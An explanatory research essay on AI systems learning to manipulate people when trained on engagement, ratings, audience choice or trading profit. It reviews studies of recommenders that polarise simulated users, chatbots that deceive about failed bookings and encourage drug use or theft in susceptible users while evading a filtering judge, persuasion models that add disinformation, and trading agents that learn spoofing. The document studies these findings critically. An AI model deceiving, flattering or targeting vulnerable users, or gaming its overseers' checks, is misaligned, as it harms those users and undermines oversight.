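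Krueger and colleagues' results suggest that A/B testing can make the whole process non-myopic even when each training step is myopic, though the researchers did not study A/B tests. A company that tries several versions of a model on users and keeps the one with the highest usage is running an outer loop. The company's choice depends on how each version has affected its users over the whole test.

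For example, suppose version B gets 2% less use than version A in its first week, but changes its users' habits and gains one percentage point a week. A wins a two-week test, but B wins a six-week test because its weekly differences are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which add up to +3. The longer test therefore favors the version that changes users' habits, even if nobody trained it to do so.

YouTube's process has this two-level structure. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe it in these terms:

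$$\theta^*(\Phi)=\arg\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}(\theta,\Phi),\qquad \Phi^*=\arg\max_\Phi M\big(\theta^*(\Phi)\big)$$

The inner step finds the ranking model's weights $\theta$ by minimising its error $\mathcal{L}_{\text{proxy}}$ on a proxy reward. The outer step chooses the configuration $\Phi$, which includes the definition of that reward, to get the best live business metrics $M$. The ranking model already looks beyond the next click, but it learns from what users do within sessions, whereas the business metrics respond over days or weeks. Language models now do much of the outer step. One agent proposes changes and tests them offline, and another decides which ones to try on real users. Wang and colleagues report several launches at YouTube, but not whether any winning version changed what users wanted.

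A/B tests usually exert much weaker selection than population-based training. The April 2025 version of ChatGPT that did best at bringing users back each day was one of a handful of candidates, whereas Krueger and colleagues' tests used populations of up to 1,000. *RecHarness* (2026) also reports that trials of changes proposed by language models are costly and noisy, and that few succeed. But automation is making trials easier to run. The agents in *AgenticRecTune* (2026) write the code for a live test, schedule it and use the results in their next round of proposals, though a person must review each test before it starts.

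A company could imitate rotation by assigning versions at random for each visit instead of each user. No version would then benefit more than the others from the habits it created. The test would also miss slow harm, such as users losing patience because of one version, since that would lower the other versions' results too.

### Simulated recommenders that change opinions

Many recommenders now count later engagement during training. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates users' opinions to increase long-term engagement. To test for it, they ask whether the recommender would have learned to act differently if its recommendations had no effect on what users later wanted. Researchers can simulate this condition, but they can't turn off a real platform's influence to make the comparison.

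The simulated recommender makes 30 suggestions to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. Following some research on social media, Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that showing people articles from the opposing side makes them more attached to their own, raising their chance of clicking on their own side's articles to at most 75%.

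A Q-learning agent learned to identify the user's political leaning in roughly the first quarter of the session, then show mostly articles from the opposing side in the second quarter, although few users clicked on them. It showed articles from the user's own side for the second half. This strategy increases total clicks if the opposing articles make the user sufficiently more likely to click on later ones. With the strongly left-wing user, the recommender loses about 2.4 clicks by showing eight right-wing articles in place of left-wing ones. If those eight articles raise the chance of a click from 40% to 75% for each of the last 15 articles, it gains about 5.3 clicks.

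The agent used the same strategy on new users whose leanings had not appeared in training. But it recommended centrist articles to centrists, whose opinions it could not change in a way that increased its reward.

A much simpler recommender earned about as much. It chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the one that had got the most clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly arrived at the manipulative strategy even though a less manipulative one was nearly as good. The similar results also suggest that a recommender could avoid the strategy without losing much engagement, although the random phase would polarise some users too. The whole result depends on how users are assumed to respond to opposing articles, and real users may respond differently.

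Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users who gradually adopt preferences that the available content satisfies more easily. They compared a myopic recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten steps. They scored the same choices by three sets of preferences: those the user had at the time, those the user started with, and those the user would have developed with random recommendations.

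| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Initial preferences | Preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users were choosing things that had no value to them by their original standards. The myopic recommender moved preferences in the same direction, but less. A penalty for shifts kept preferences closer to where they began, but engagement fell by 30%. The penalised recommender scored high in the other two columns partly because its reward included both measures.

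Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that rewards manipulation. Their simulated users act more predictably when they hold certain preferences, so moving users towards those preferences raises engagement. The experiment shows that a large change in what people want can go unnoticed when only engagement is measured, but it does not show how often real recommenders cause such a change.

### Earlier or later preferences

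Which recommender is best depends on which of the table's three columns is used, and choosing a column is not a technical matter. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later, she asks for fast food. The assistant must then override either her earlier request or her present one. The problem gets harder if the assistant itself has soothed away her concerns about her health and she is now content.

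To make the question precise, the researchers let the reward depend on the person's state of mind $\theta$, which the system can change. The same action $a$ can then have two different values, $R_\theta(a)$ and $R_{\theta'}(a)$. In their main example, a system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first exposure at −100. It turns him into a believer, who rates each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone scores zero, the total for exposing him $H$ times is

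$$-100+100(H-1)$$

This is positive whenever $H$ is more than 2, so a system that adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans three or more steps ahead. Recommenders trained on long-term engagement total up feedback in roughly the same way, because they count each click according to what the user wants at the time.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases where the user has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the average reward available after the influence is higher than the best average without it, influence is the best strategy over a long enough horizon, because the initial loss of reward happens only once while the gain continues. If influence first loses 100 units of reward and then gains 0.01 per step, the gains make up for the loss after 10,000 steps.

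Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him here, but it can fail in other cases. If Bob already believes the theories when training begins, the system will keep him a believer, even if he would otherwise have changed his mind. The system may also change a person to satisfy their initial wishes. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, even though he is miserable.

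Judging the system by users' final preferences is no safer, because a system that converts Bob thoroughly enough will always get his approval. Designers could instead use the preferences a person would have developed without the system, but they would have to estimate them. This standard also prevents the system from helping someone develop better preferences. Under it, the system would still steer Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition without the system's influence.

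A myopic system avoids influence that takes several steps to increase its reward, but it can still exploit influence that increases its reward immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but erodes the user's trust, which reduces later clicks. A system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid clickbait because its reward includes those later clicks, and this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons. However, a longer horizon may also reward the system for building addictive habits in its users.

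### Influence that people would welcome

One reply is that a system shouldn't always avoid changing people. Teachers and therapists change what people want, and people often go to them for that reason. Krueger and colleagues likewise don't want to prevent changes that come from good arguments or evidence. They distinguish removing a learner's incentive to change users' preferences from giving it an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. The second incentive could make the learner work against a user's own growth.

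It is hard to say which changes are legitimate. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) distinguish permissible change from manipulation and argue that people's preferences about how their own preferences change should matter. Someone might welcome a system that gets them to enjoy exercise but object to one that gets them to enjoy gambling. Bob's numbers don't show this difference, because the same −100 and +100 could describe a person who dreads exercise and then comes to love it, and many people would approve of that influence.

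Sometimes a person's later preferences should count for more than their earlier ones because the person has learned something. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that this reasoning does not settle cases of genuine value change, in which the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. For example, a person who moves from valuing ambition to valuing family life may not have been mistaken at either time.

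Carroll and colleagues propose a cautious rule. A system may influence someone only if every version of that person, before and after, would consider the result at least as good as what would have happened had the system done nothing. The rule permits a lesson that both the beginner and the expert would endorse. It forbids converting Bob and making Derek a poet, but it would also forbid helping the person who dreads exercise if their present self objected strongly enough. When people's earlier and later selves disagree, the system's only option is often to do nothing.

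*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift preferences, compared with what would have happened under a baseline. For a teaching system, the baseline could be a human tutor, so that ordinary learning would not count as excessive influence. Such limits could prevent a rapid conversion without banning all change. But a limit on size does not separate good changes from bad ones, so designers would still have to judge which changes are good when they chose the baseline.

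## Language models that exploit the people who rate them

A recommender can influence people only through the items it selects, but a chatbot writes its own messages. Users also tell it about their worries, habits and plans, so it can adapt its influence to each person. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to do this when its reward came from users' ratings. Language models simulated the users and their ratings. The model in training was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024 that is far weaker than today's chatbots.

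### Training on simulated thumbs

In each round of training, the latest version of the model answers thousands of simulated users. A second language model plays each user and rates the answers from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-downs. An update method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization then makes the well-rated answers more likely and the badly rated ones less likely. It can learn from single ratings, so it doesn't need several answers to the same prompt. The researchers repeated the rounds until the average rating stopped rising.

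In the therapy setting, simulated users described a problem such as drinking, gambling or violent anger, and wanted to give in to it. They liked answers that supported this wish, and the model learned to write them. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of selling medicine from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and described the theft as a temporary loan.

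In the booking setting, the model tries to reserve a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, and the booking software always returns an error. Users can't see the error and tend to give a low rating when the model admits it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations it asked for more details as if there had been no error, or tried to talk the user out of the booking, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.

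In the advice setting, users were undecided about trying something risky, such as smoking or gambling. Another model estimated how likely each user was to go ahead after reading the advice. Users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings, so the trained model left out the risks. In the political setting, the model tended to agree with users before training, and it learned to agree strongly even with extreme views.

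The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though Llama's developers had trained it to avoid such answers. Three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model also became more harmful, including one with 27 billion parameters. The harmful behaviour did not require long-term planning, because the conversations contained only one or two answers from the model. Williams and colleagues also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training on them was too unstable to produce more harm than training on the short ones.

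### When 2% of users are susceptible

In these experiments, every user rewarded harmful answers. That is least plausible in therapy, where many people would welcome an uncomfortable truth. The researchers therefore changed the therapy setting so that only some users, whom they call "gameable", gave high ratings for harmful encouragement. The model also saw notes on each user, similar to a chatbot's memory, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

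Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while answering the others properly. It treated susceptible users about as badly as it did when they made up a much larger share.

The researchers illustrated this with pairs of almost identical users. In one pair, the user was a restaurant owner who had given up methamphetamine three days earlier. He asked a model trained with 10% susceptible users whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model urged him to take it when notes about him said he was overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but warned him about relapsing when they said he was open to other ways of managing stress.

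A little arithmetic shows why targeting pays. Let $v$ be the share of susceptible users. Suppose a harmful answer raises the rating by $a$ with a susceptible user and lowers it by $b$ with anyone else. A model that can't tell users apart gains from harmful answers only if

$$va>(1-v)b$$

With $v=0.02$, $a$ would have to be more than 49 times as large as $b$ for indiscriminate harm to increase the model's average reward. A model that can identify susceptible users gains $a$ from each of them and loses nothing with the rest. A large majority of sensible users therefore discourages indiscriminate harm but not harm targeted at susceptible users.

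Averages over all users can hide the damage completely. Suppose 2% of a model's answers are harmful before training, whoever is asking. Afterwards, the rate is 90% for susceptible users and 0.2% for everyone else. If 2% of users are susceptible, the average is

$$0.02\times0.90+0.98\times0.002\approx0.020$$

which is still 2%. But if a million people each get one answer, the number of susceptible people who get a harmful one has risen from 400 to 18,000. A test that included only ordinary users would even show a tenfold improvement.

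In an online post about the study, Williams and colleagues argue that the number of susceptible users matters more than their share. They point out that a language model can learn about Paris without Paris making up 5% of its training data. If one person in 10,000 were susceptible, a service with 100 million users would have 10,000 such people to learn from.

However, the researchers' selection of conversations may have made the pattern easier to learn. If they ranked all users' conversations together, as their published algorithm suggests, the thumbs-ups came from the top 6.25%. Susceptible users, who made up 2% of the population, could then have supplied up to $2/6.25=32\%$ of the thumbs-ups. Real ratings may also come disproportionately from certain users, but the study can't show by how much.

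Paid raters are harder to target, because a model usually knows nothing about them, whereas users have often just described their problems to it.

### Remedies that failed or backfired

Adding standard safety examples to every round of training reduced the harm only slightly, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

The researchers also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the training conversations and discard the harmful ones. For the filter, they tried a plain instruction, a written set of principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using some of the rejected answers as thumbs-downs instead of discarding them. Filtering often helped, but no version worked reliably in every setting.

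In therapy and politics, the judge detected most of the harmful answers, yet the model learned to produce them. By the end of the therapy training, the judge was rejecting almost every conversation. Williams and colleagues think the model extrapolated from the milder conversations that the judge let through. Suppose an answer with one warning about drinking gets better ratings than an answer with three. Both pass the judge, but the update trains the model to give fewer warnings, and a later version may give none. Removing harmful examples is therefore not enough if the more harmful of the remaining answers still get better ratings.

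In booking and advice, the judge failed to catch subtler behaviour. With the filter in place, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead talked users out of booking. Many of these conversations passed the filter, even though the judge was given the error message and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. The new behaviour is also harder for users to detect, because a traveller will eventually discover that a reservation doesn't exist but may never learn why the chatbot advised against the trip.

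Standard tests missed the problem too. The researchers used published tests of sycophancy, including one that checks whether a model changes its quiz answer when the user suggests a wrong one. They also used a toxicity test in which the model completes unfinished sentences. Training often had little effect on the scores, and it had none when 2% of users were susceptible. The test prompts didn't resemble messages from a susceptible user asking for encouragement, so they didn't trigger the behaviour. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores without removing the harmful behaviour in therapy, which could give a company false confidence.

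A reader of the post asked whether the tests would reveal the harm if run in the context of susceptible users. One of the researchers guessed that adding a description of such a user to each prompt would make the scores much worse, but had not yet checked.

Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers asked the model to write out its reasoning before answering, it usually justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, and the model concluded that they were wrong. Training had never rewarded written reasoning, so the distorted justifications were a side effect of rewarding the answers.

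### How realistic the susceptible users were

The researchers designed the study's simulated users to reward harmful answers. Outside the study, booking software does not fail every time, and people who take up a risky habit do not reliably have a good experience. In three of the four settings, the simulated user was the same Llama model as the one being trained, so the trained model may have learned to exploit quirks that people don't share.

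Williams and colleagues concede that parts of their setup are unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge in plausible settings, not to estimate how common it is. Their main reply is the 2% result, which requires only a small minority of real users to reward harmful answers. They think such a minority probably exists because people enjoy validation, rate answers before the consequences arrive, and cannot see everything a chatbot does. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead real evaluators about factual and coding questions.

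Another objection is that the notes made susceptible users easy to recognise. The researchers tested this in follow-up experiments in which half of the users were susceptible:

- When the notes differed only in whether the user liked red or blue, the model learned the pattern faster than before.
- When there were no notes and the opening messages gave only faint clues, the model struggled to tell users apart in conversations with one answer, but had no trouble in those with two.
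- When the opening messages were identical, the model had to work out the difference during the conversation. It behaved harmfully with 75% of susceptible users and 20% of the others.

These results show that the model doesn't need a description of the user as gullible. They don't show that it could target a 2% minority on the basis of weak clues. Suppose it could distinguish users only as well as in the experiment with identical openings. If 2% of users were susceptible, the share of its targets who really were susceptible would be

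$$\frac{0.02\times0.75}{0.02\times0.75+0.98\times0.20}\approx0.07$$

The other 93% would be ordinary users, whose low ratings would discourage the behaviour unless $a$ were at least 13 times as large as $b$. So a model needs clear clues about who belongs to a very small group in order to target it. A chatbot with access to months of a user's conversations may well have them.

### What later studies and real ratings add

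*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest follow-up and is also a simulation. Hu and colleagues trained a slightly newer Llama model on ratings from therapy users and varied the share of biased users, who approved of harmful support. After training, the model was deceptive in 27.9% of cases on a separate test with no biased users, 30.5% with 10%, 28.8% with 20% and 36.5% when all users were biased. The percentages fit a test of about 180 cases, which would give each figure a random error of more than 3 points, so the rise at 10% could be chance. The upward trend over the whole range is more convincing. Hu and colleagues measured general dishonesty, not whether the model treated biased users differently.

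Conversations with real users provide evidence for part of the mechanism. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from about a week in December 2025. In roughly one in 300, the user showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Fewer than one in 1,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion.

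The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025, looking for ones that could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over personal decisions. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential to do any of these received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. When users appeared to have acted against their own values, ratings were well below average, often because the users regretted what they had done. Some, for example, regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted.

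This is real-world evidence that user ratings can favour potentially harmful answers, especially when users don't notice the harm. It does not show that training on these ratings would produce a model that targets vulnerable people. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and we don't know how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The vulnerable users also don't correspond to the 2% in the simulation, since someone in a crisis may well give a harmful answer a thumbs-down.

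Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. For each of 360 artificial prompts, they used it to pick the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers. This barely changed the rate of potentially harmful answers. A reward based on broader judgements may avoid the incentive that raw thumbs-ups create, but this one did not correct the behaviour.

### Messages trained to win an audience

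Sellers care less about ratings than about which message wins the customer. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on an audience's choices between messages. The audience was again simulated. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles, and were instructed to stay faithful to the source material.

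For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated an audience of 20 people, who each chose the message that would get their purchase, vote or like. Training reinforced the message that the majority chose. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

After training with text feedback, Qwen beat its untrained version in 50.5% of choices in sales, 53.0% in elections and 57.5% on social media. Llama's figures were 55.9%, 54.9% and 52.4%. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to check the messages for problems. The table shows the share it flagged before and after this training.

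| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Elections: populist language | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. Another changed the death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80.

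The simulated audience saw only the two messages, so it had no source against which to check an invented detail. Suppose a share $f$ of pitches contain such details, and these pitches win 60% of the time against pitches without them. The share among the winning pitches is then

$$f'=f^2+2f(1-f)\times0.6$$

If $f$ starts at 2%, one round of selection raises it to 2.4%. If each new version of the model reproduced the share in its training data, ten rounds would raise it to about 11%. El and Zou carried out only one round, so even a strong incentive might have produced only small changes, and their experiment doesn't show what repeated training would do.

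The paper's abstract makes the results look more uniform than they are. It reports a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%, but Llama's disinformation on the same task fell by 29%. For elections, it combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. Some differences are also tiny. Each test covered 1,024 messages, so Llama's increase in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches, well within random error. Qwen's increase in social media disinformation, about 32 posts, is too large to dismiss as chance.

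The measures are crude as well. The disinformation check tested only whether a message contained numbers that were not in the source, so it would flag a correct statistic from elsewhere and miss a false claim without numbers. The populism check searched for charged phrases such as "fight for the people", which a candidate can use honestly.

The results also depended on the audience. The main experiment gave its simulated people short biographies, including one of Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, misrepresentation still rose by an average of 18% and populism by 19%. Disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell by about 6%.

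El and Zou checked one of the gains with real people. In a survey covering 49 products, 38 participants compared sales pitches from Llama before and after training. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. The uncertainty is larger than the paper's estimate because each participant made about 24 choices. Still, the result suggests that the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to which pitches people find persuasive.

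The participants did not spend their own money or receive the products, so they had no chance to discover a false claim. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can use outside knowledge and penalise fabrications, which might reduce the deception.

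## Trading agents whose orders move the price

Unlike a sales agent, which has to persuade a customer, a trading agent can raise its reward through its own orders, because they change the prices at which it trades next. Most trading agents, however, are trained and tested in settings where their orders don't move prices.

### What a replay of past prices leaves out

A backtest is a closed environment in which software replays recorded prices, the agent decides what to buy or sell, and the software calculates the profit. Engineers can rerun 2022 as often as they like, and if the agent buys a million shares on Monday, Tuesday's recorded price stays the same. In a real market, an order that size would push the price up, and other traders would respond.

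Careful backtests charge agents for moving the price. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, describes one that adds a cost proportional to the square root of the order's share of normal daily volume and caps each order at 1% of that volume. The charge makes large orders more expensive but doesn't change the next recorded price, so an agent trained in such a replay can't learn to move the price. Its profits may also be disappointing if it later trades larger amounts than the replay allowed for.

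A replay can also give the agent information before it was published. Suppose a company publishes good results at 16:05, five minutes after the New York market closes. Many backtests match news to prices by date, so the agent reads the results and buys at that day's 16:00 price. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and bets against the share after bad news. When news was matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade on 2026 data. When each headline was shown only after its publication minute and trades were made at the next opening, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. An agent rewarded in the first replay would learn a rule that works only because of the date-matching error.

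Language models may also remember the test period. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how shares had moved during parts of 2022, without giving it any data. The ranking implied by its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual ranking. For a period after the model's training data ended, the correlation fell to 0.25, which was not clearly different from zero.

### A round trip that moves the price

Economists divide an order's effect on the price into two parts. *Temporary impact* is the extra cost of getting this order filled now, and it is gone by the next order. *Permanent impact* is a shift in the market price that remains. If $v_t$ is the quantity bought at step $t$ (negative for a sale), a common model is

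$$\tilde S_t=S_{t-1}+\kappa v_t,\qquad S_t=S_{t-1}+f(v_t)+\text{noise}$$

Here $\tilde S_t$ is the price the agent pays or receives, $S_t$ is the market price afterwards, $\kappa$ sets the temporary impact and $f$ is the permanent impact.

Take a price of 100 and let $\kappa$ be 0.05. The agent buys one unit in each of six steps, then sells three units in each of two steps. Leaving out the noise, the result depends on how the market price responds:

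| Permanent impact of an order of size $v$ | Paid for 6 units | Received for 6 units | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600.30 | 599.10 | −1.20 |
| $0.1v$ | 601.80 | 601.80 | 0 |
| $0.1\sqrt{v}$ | 601.80 | 602.18 | +0.38 |

In the last two rows, the purchases raise the price to 100.60, and the agent sells the first three units at 100.45. If impact is proportional to size, this sale lowers the market price by 0.30, and the other three units sell at 100.15. If impact is proportional to the square root of size, the price falls by only 0.17, and the other three sell at about 100.28. In that case, the six small purchases raise the price by more than the two large sales lower it.

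The agent starts and ends holding no units and makes no forecast, so its profit comes only from moving the price. The people who bought from it paid 100.36 per unit on average, and the price then settled at 100.25.

The curve is essential. If permanent impact is $\theta v$, the profit on any round trip is

$$\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2}-\kappa\right)\sum_t v_t^2$$

With $\theta=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.05$, this is zero however the agent arranges its orders. Many studies have found that the immediate response to single trades is curved, but the example makes the stronger assumption that the *lasting* response is curved.

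The first row matches a backtest with a fair charge for temporary impact, so an agent trained there would learn to avoid this round trip. If a live market matched the third row, the same reward would encourage it.

### A learning agent against a rival with a model

Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, tested whether an agent could find such round trips by trial and error. Their simulated market follows the equations above, with 21 steps and a permanent impact proportional to $|v|^{0.1}$. This curve is extreme because an order ten times as large moves the price only 26% further.

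The learning agent's inputs were its holdings, the time and the price, and it trained for 500 rounds. The comparison method started with the correct form of the equations, estimated the numbers in them from 500 or 5,000 simulated orders, and then calculated the best plan. Both had to end each round with no holdings. The researchers then tested the resulting plans in 1,000 new rounds. The table gives the average profit per round, in ten-thousandths of the currency unit, at three levels of volatility (the size of the random price movements).

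| Trader | Low (0.0020) | Medium (0.0030) | High (0.0168) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning agent, 500 rounds | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Rival, 500 orders | −1,071 | −2,562 | −5,942 |
| Rival, 5,000 orders | 13 | 1 | −4,082 |
| Simple buy-then-sell plan using the true numbers | 13 | 14 | 32 |

At low and medium volatility, the learning agent's profit was too consistent to be due to chance. With 500 orders, the rival estimated price impact badly and lost heavily, but with 5,000 it beat the learning agent at low volatility, where accurate estimates are easier to get.

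At high volatility, the learner's profit could not be distinguished from zero. Random price movements average out, so they don't remove the expected profit, but they make it harder to detect. Given the spread of the learner's results, a test would need roughly 6,200 rounds to detect a profit of that size. Tsaknaki and colleagues derived the high volatility level from Microsoft's share price and chose it as the realistic one. The learner's clear successes came at volatility less than a fifth as high.

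The training reward also makes the result harder to interpret. Buying costs money, but the reward at each step, $S_tv_t-\kappa v_t^2$, credited the agent with the value of what it bought. The agent learned to buy for 20 steps and then had to sell everything in the last one. With the sign of the first term reversed, it learned to sell first and buy back at the end. Under a curved response, spreading trades over many steps and reversing them in one can be profitable in either direction. The agent's profit may therefore come as much from the reward and the forced final trade as from anything it learned about price impact. A run with proportional impact, where every round trip would lose money at these settings, would help separate the two explanations.

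### An agent that discovers spoofing

A trader can also move a price with orders that never go through. In *spoofing*, someone who owns shares places large bids just below the current price without intending to buy. Other traders see what looks like demand and raise their own bids. The spoofer sells to them and cancels the false bids.

*Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) describes an early simulation in which an agent could choose manipulative actions as well as honest ones. Spoofing was often among the best choices until the researchers added large enough fines. Making the effect of spoofing less certain didn't eliminate it. The designers had already worked out how to manipulate the market, so the agent only had to choose to do it.

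Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, gave trading agents a set of ordinary actions: buy now, place bids slightly below the price, refresh or cancel them, sell, or do nothing. The reward was the profit on completed trades, minus a small cost for each message to the exchange. The simulated market had 1,000 slower traders and ten fast ones that predicted prices from the order book, the list of orders waiting to be filled. Agents trained for ten simulated days and were then tested on ten more.

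Byrd also trained a detector on the orders of a hand-written spoofing program. It reads a trader's last 20 orders and cancellations and gives a score $\Theta$ between 0 and 1. In one form of guidance, the reward $r$ for a profitable sale becomes

$$r'=r(1-\Theta)$$

so a profit of $1,000 with a score of 0.9 counts as only $100. In the other form, the agent becomes less likely to choose actions that would raise the score. The average results per simulated day were:

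| Agent | Its profit | Detector score | Result for the order-book traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unable to place or cancel waiting bids | $405 | 0.000 | −$1,776 |
| Unrestricted | $61,764 | 0.755 | −$756,587 |
| Guided through its choice of actions | $21,871 | 0.043 | −$83,964 |
| Guided through its reward | $19,987 | 0.072 | −$86,130 |

The unrestricted agent learned to spoof without being steered towards it, because spoofing was profitable. In this comparison, which used false bids of 2,500 shares, the guided agent earned about two thirds less than the unrestricted one. With false bids of 1,500 shares, the unrestricted agent earned $120,997.

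Byrd concludes that the guided agents stayed profitable without learning to spoof, but they may still have been misleading the order-book traders in ways the detector didn't recognise. In the table, the guided agents earned about 50 times as much as the agent that could not spoof, and the order-book traders lost about 47 times as much to them. The detector was trained on a single hand-written strategy, and its only inputs were whether each message was an order or a cancellation and whether it concerned buying or selling. Byrd acknowledges that guidance can inhibit only what the detector recognises. The therapy chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues became harmful in a similar way, even though a judge was removing the worst conversations.

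The order-book traders in the simulation also never adapted. A real firm that lost this much would change its program or switch it off, so the size of the profits is weak evidence about real markets. Byrd had also checked beforehand that spoofing was profitable in this market. The experiment still shows that a reward for profit is enough to produce spoofing when the agent has the necessary actions and the other traders can be fooled.

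US law defines spoofing by the intent to cancel an order before it goes through, and the regulator's guidance excludes merely reckless trading. Byrd therefore suggests that an agent might not be breaking the law if it learned to spoof without anyone intending it.

### Posts that help the trade

A second simulation, in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* (Byrd, 2025), gives a trading agent a way to influence other traders directly. The agent chooses how many shares to buy or sell and also outputs a number from −1 to 1. A small language model, Llama 3.2, turns that number into a social media post with a matching tone, from extremely negative to extremely positive. Another simulated trader reads a sample of recent posts and buys or sells based on their overall mood. The rest of the market consists of real Nasdaq orders from five days, replayed through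 a simulated exchange.

The reward was the percentage change in the value of the agent's portfolio, and the agent was never told what its second output did. It made an average of $533 a day across nine securities without posts and $803 with them, about 50% more. Profit rose for seven of the nine, including Tesla (from $826 to $1,344), and fell for Google's parent company (from $742 to $299) and Palantir (from $33 to −$15).

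Byrd concludes that the agent learned to influence prices through its posts. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Each security had only about 20 trials, and daily results vary by thousands of dollars. If the trials were independent, the random error in the $270 difference is about $197. If each security were equally likely to go up or down, at least seven of nine would rise about 9% of the time. Both versions traded on the same five days, so a day-by-day comparison could be more precise.

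The trader who read the posts lost only about $2.50 a day more than before, so almost none of the additional $270 can have come from that trader. The agent may have profited by trading with the replayed orders at prices that the reader had moved. If so, part of the gain came from orders that, like prices in a backtest, couldn't change in response to the market.

All these figures come from the hour of trading the agent had trained on. In a separate test without the reader, the agent earned an average of $518 in its training hour, but only $20 in a later half-hour of the same day. Byrd did not test whether the gain from posting carried over to new data.

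### Language models with real money

In 2025 and 2026, several groups let language models trade in live markets. The start-up Nof1 ran the best-known trial, Alpha Arena. In its first season, from October 18 to November 3, 2025, six models each had $10,000 of real money to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, which allowed them to bet with borrowed funds. The final balances, as reported by ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, were:

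| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

Together, the trading agents lost about 30% of the money. In a later round with US technology shares, eight models each entered four two-week contests. A Bloomberg story carried by ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that only 6 of the 32 results were profitable and that the models lost about a third of their capital. Given the same prompt, one model made 158 trades and another made 1,418.

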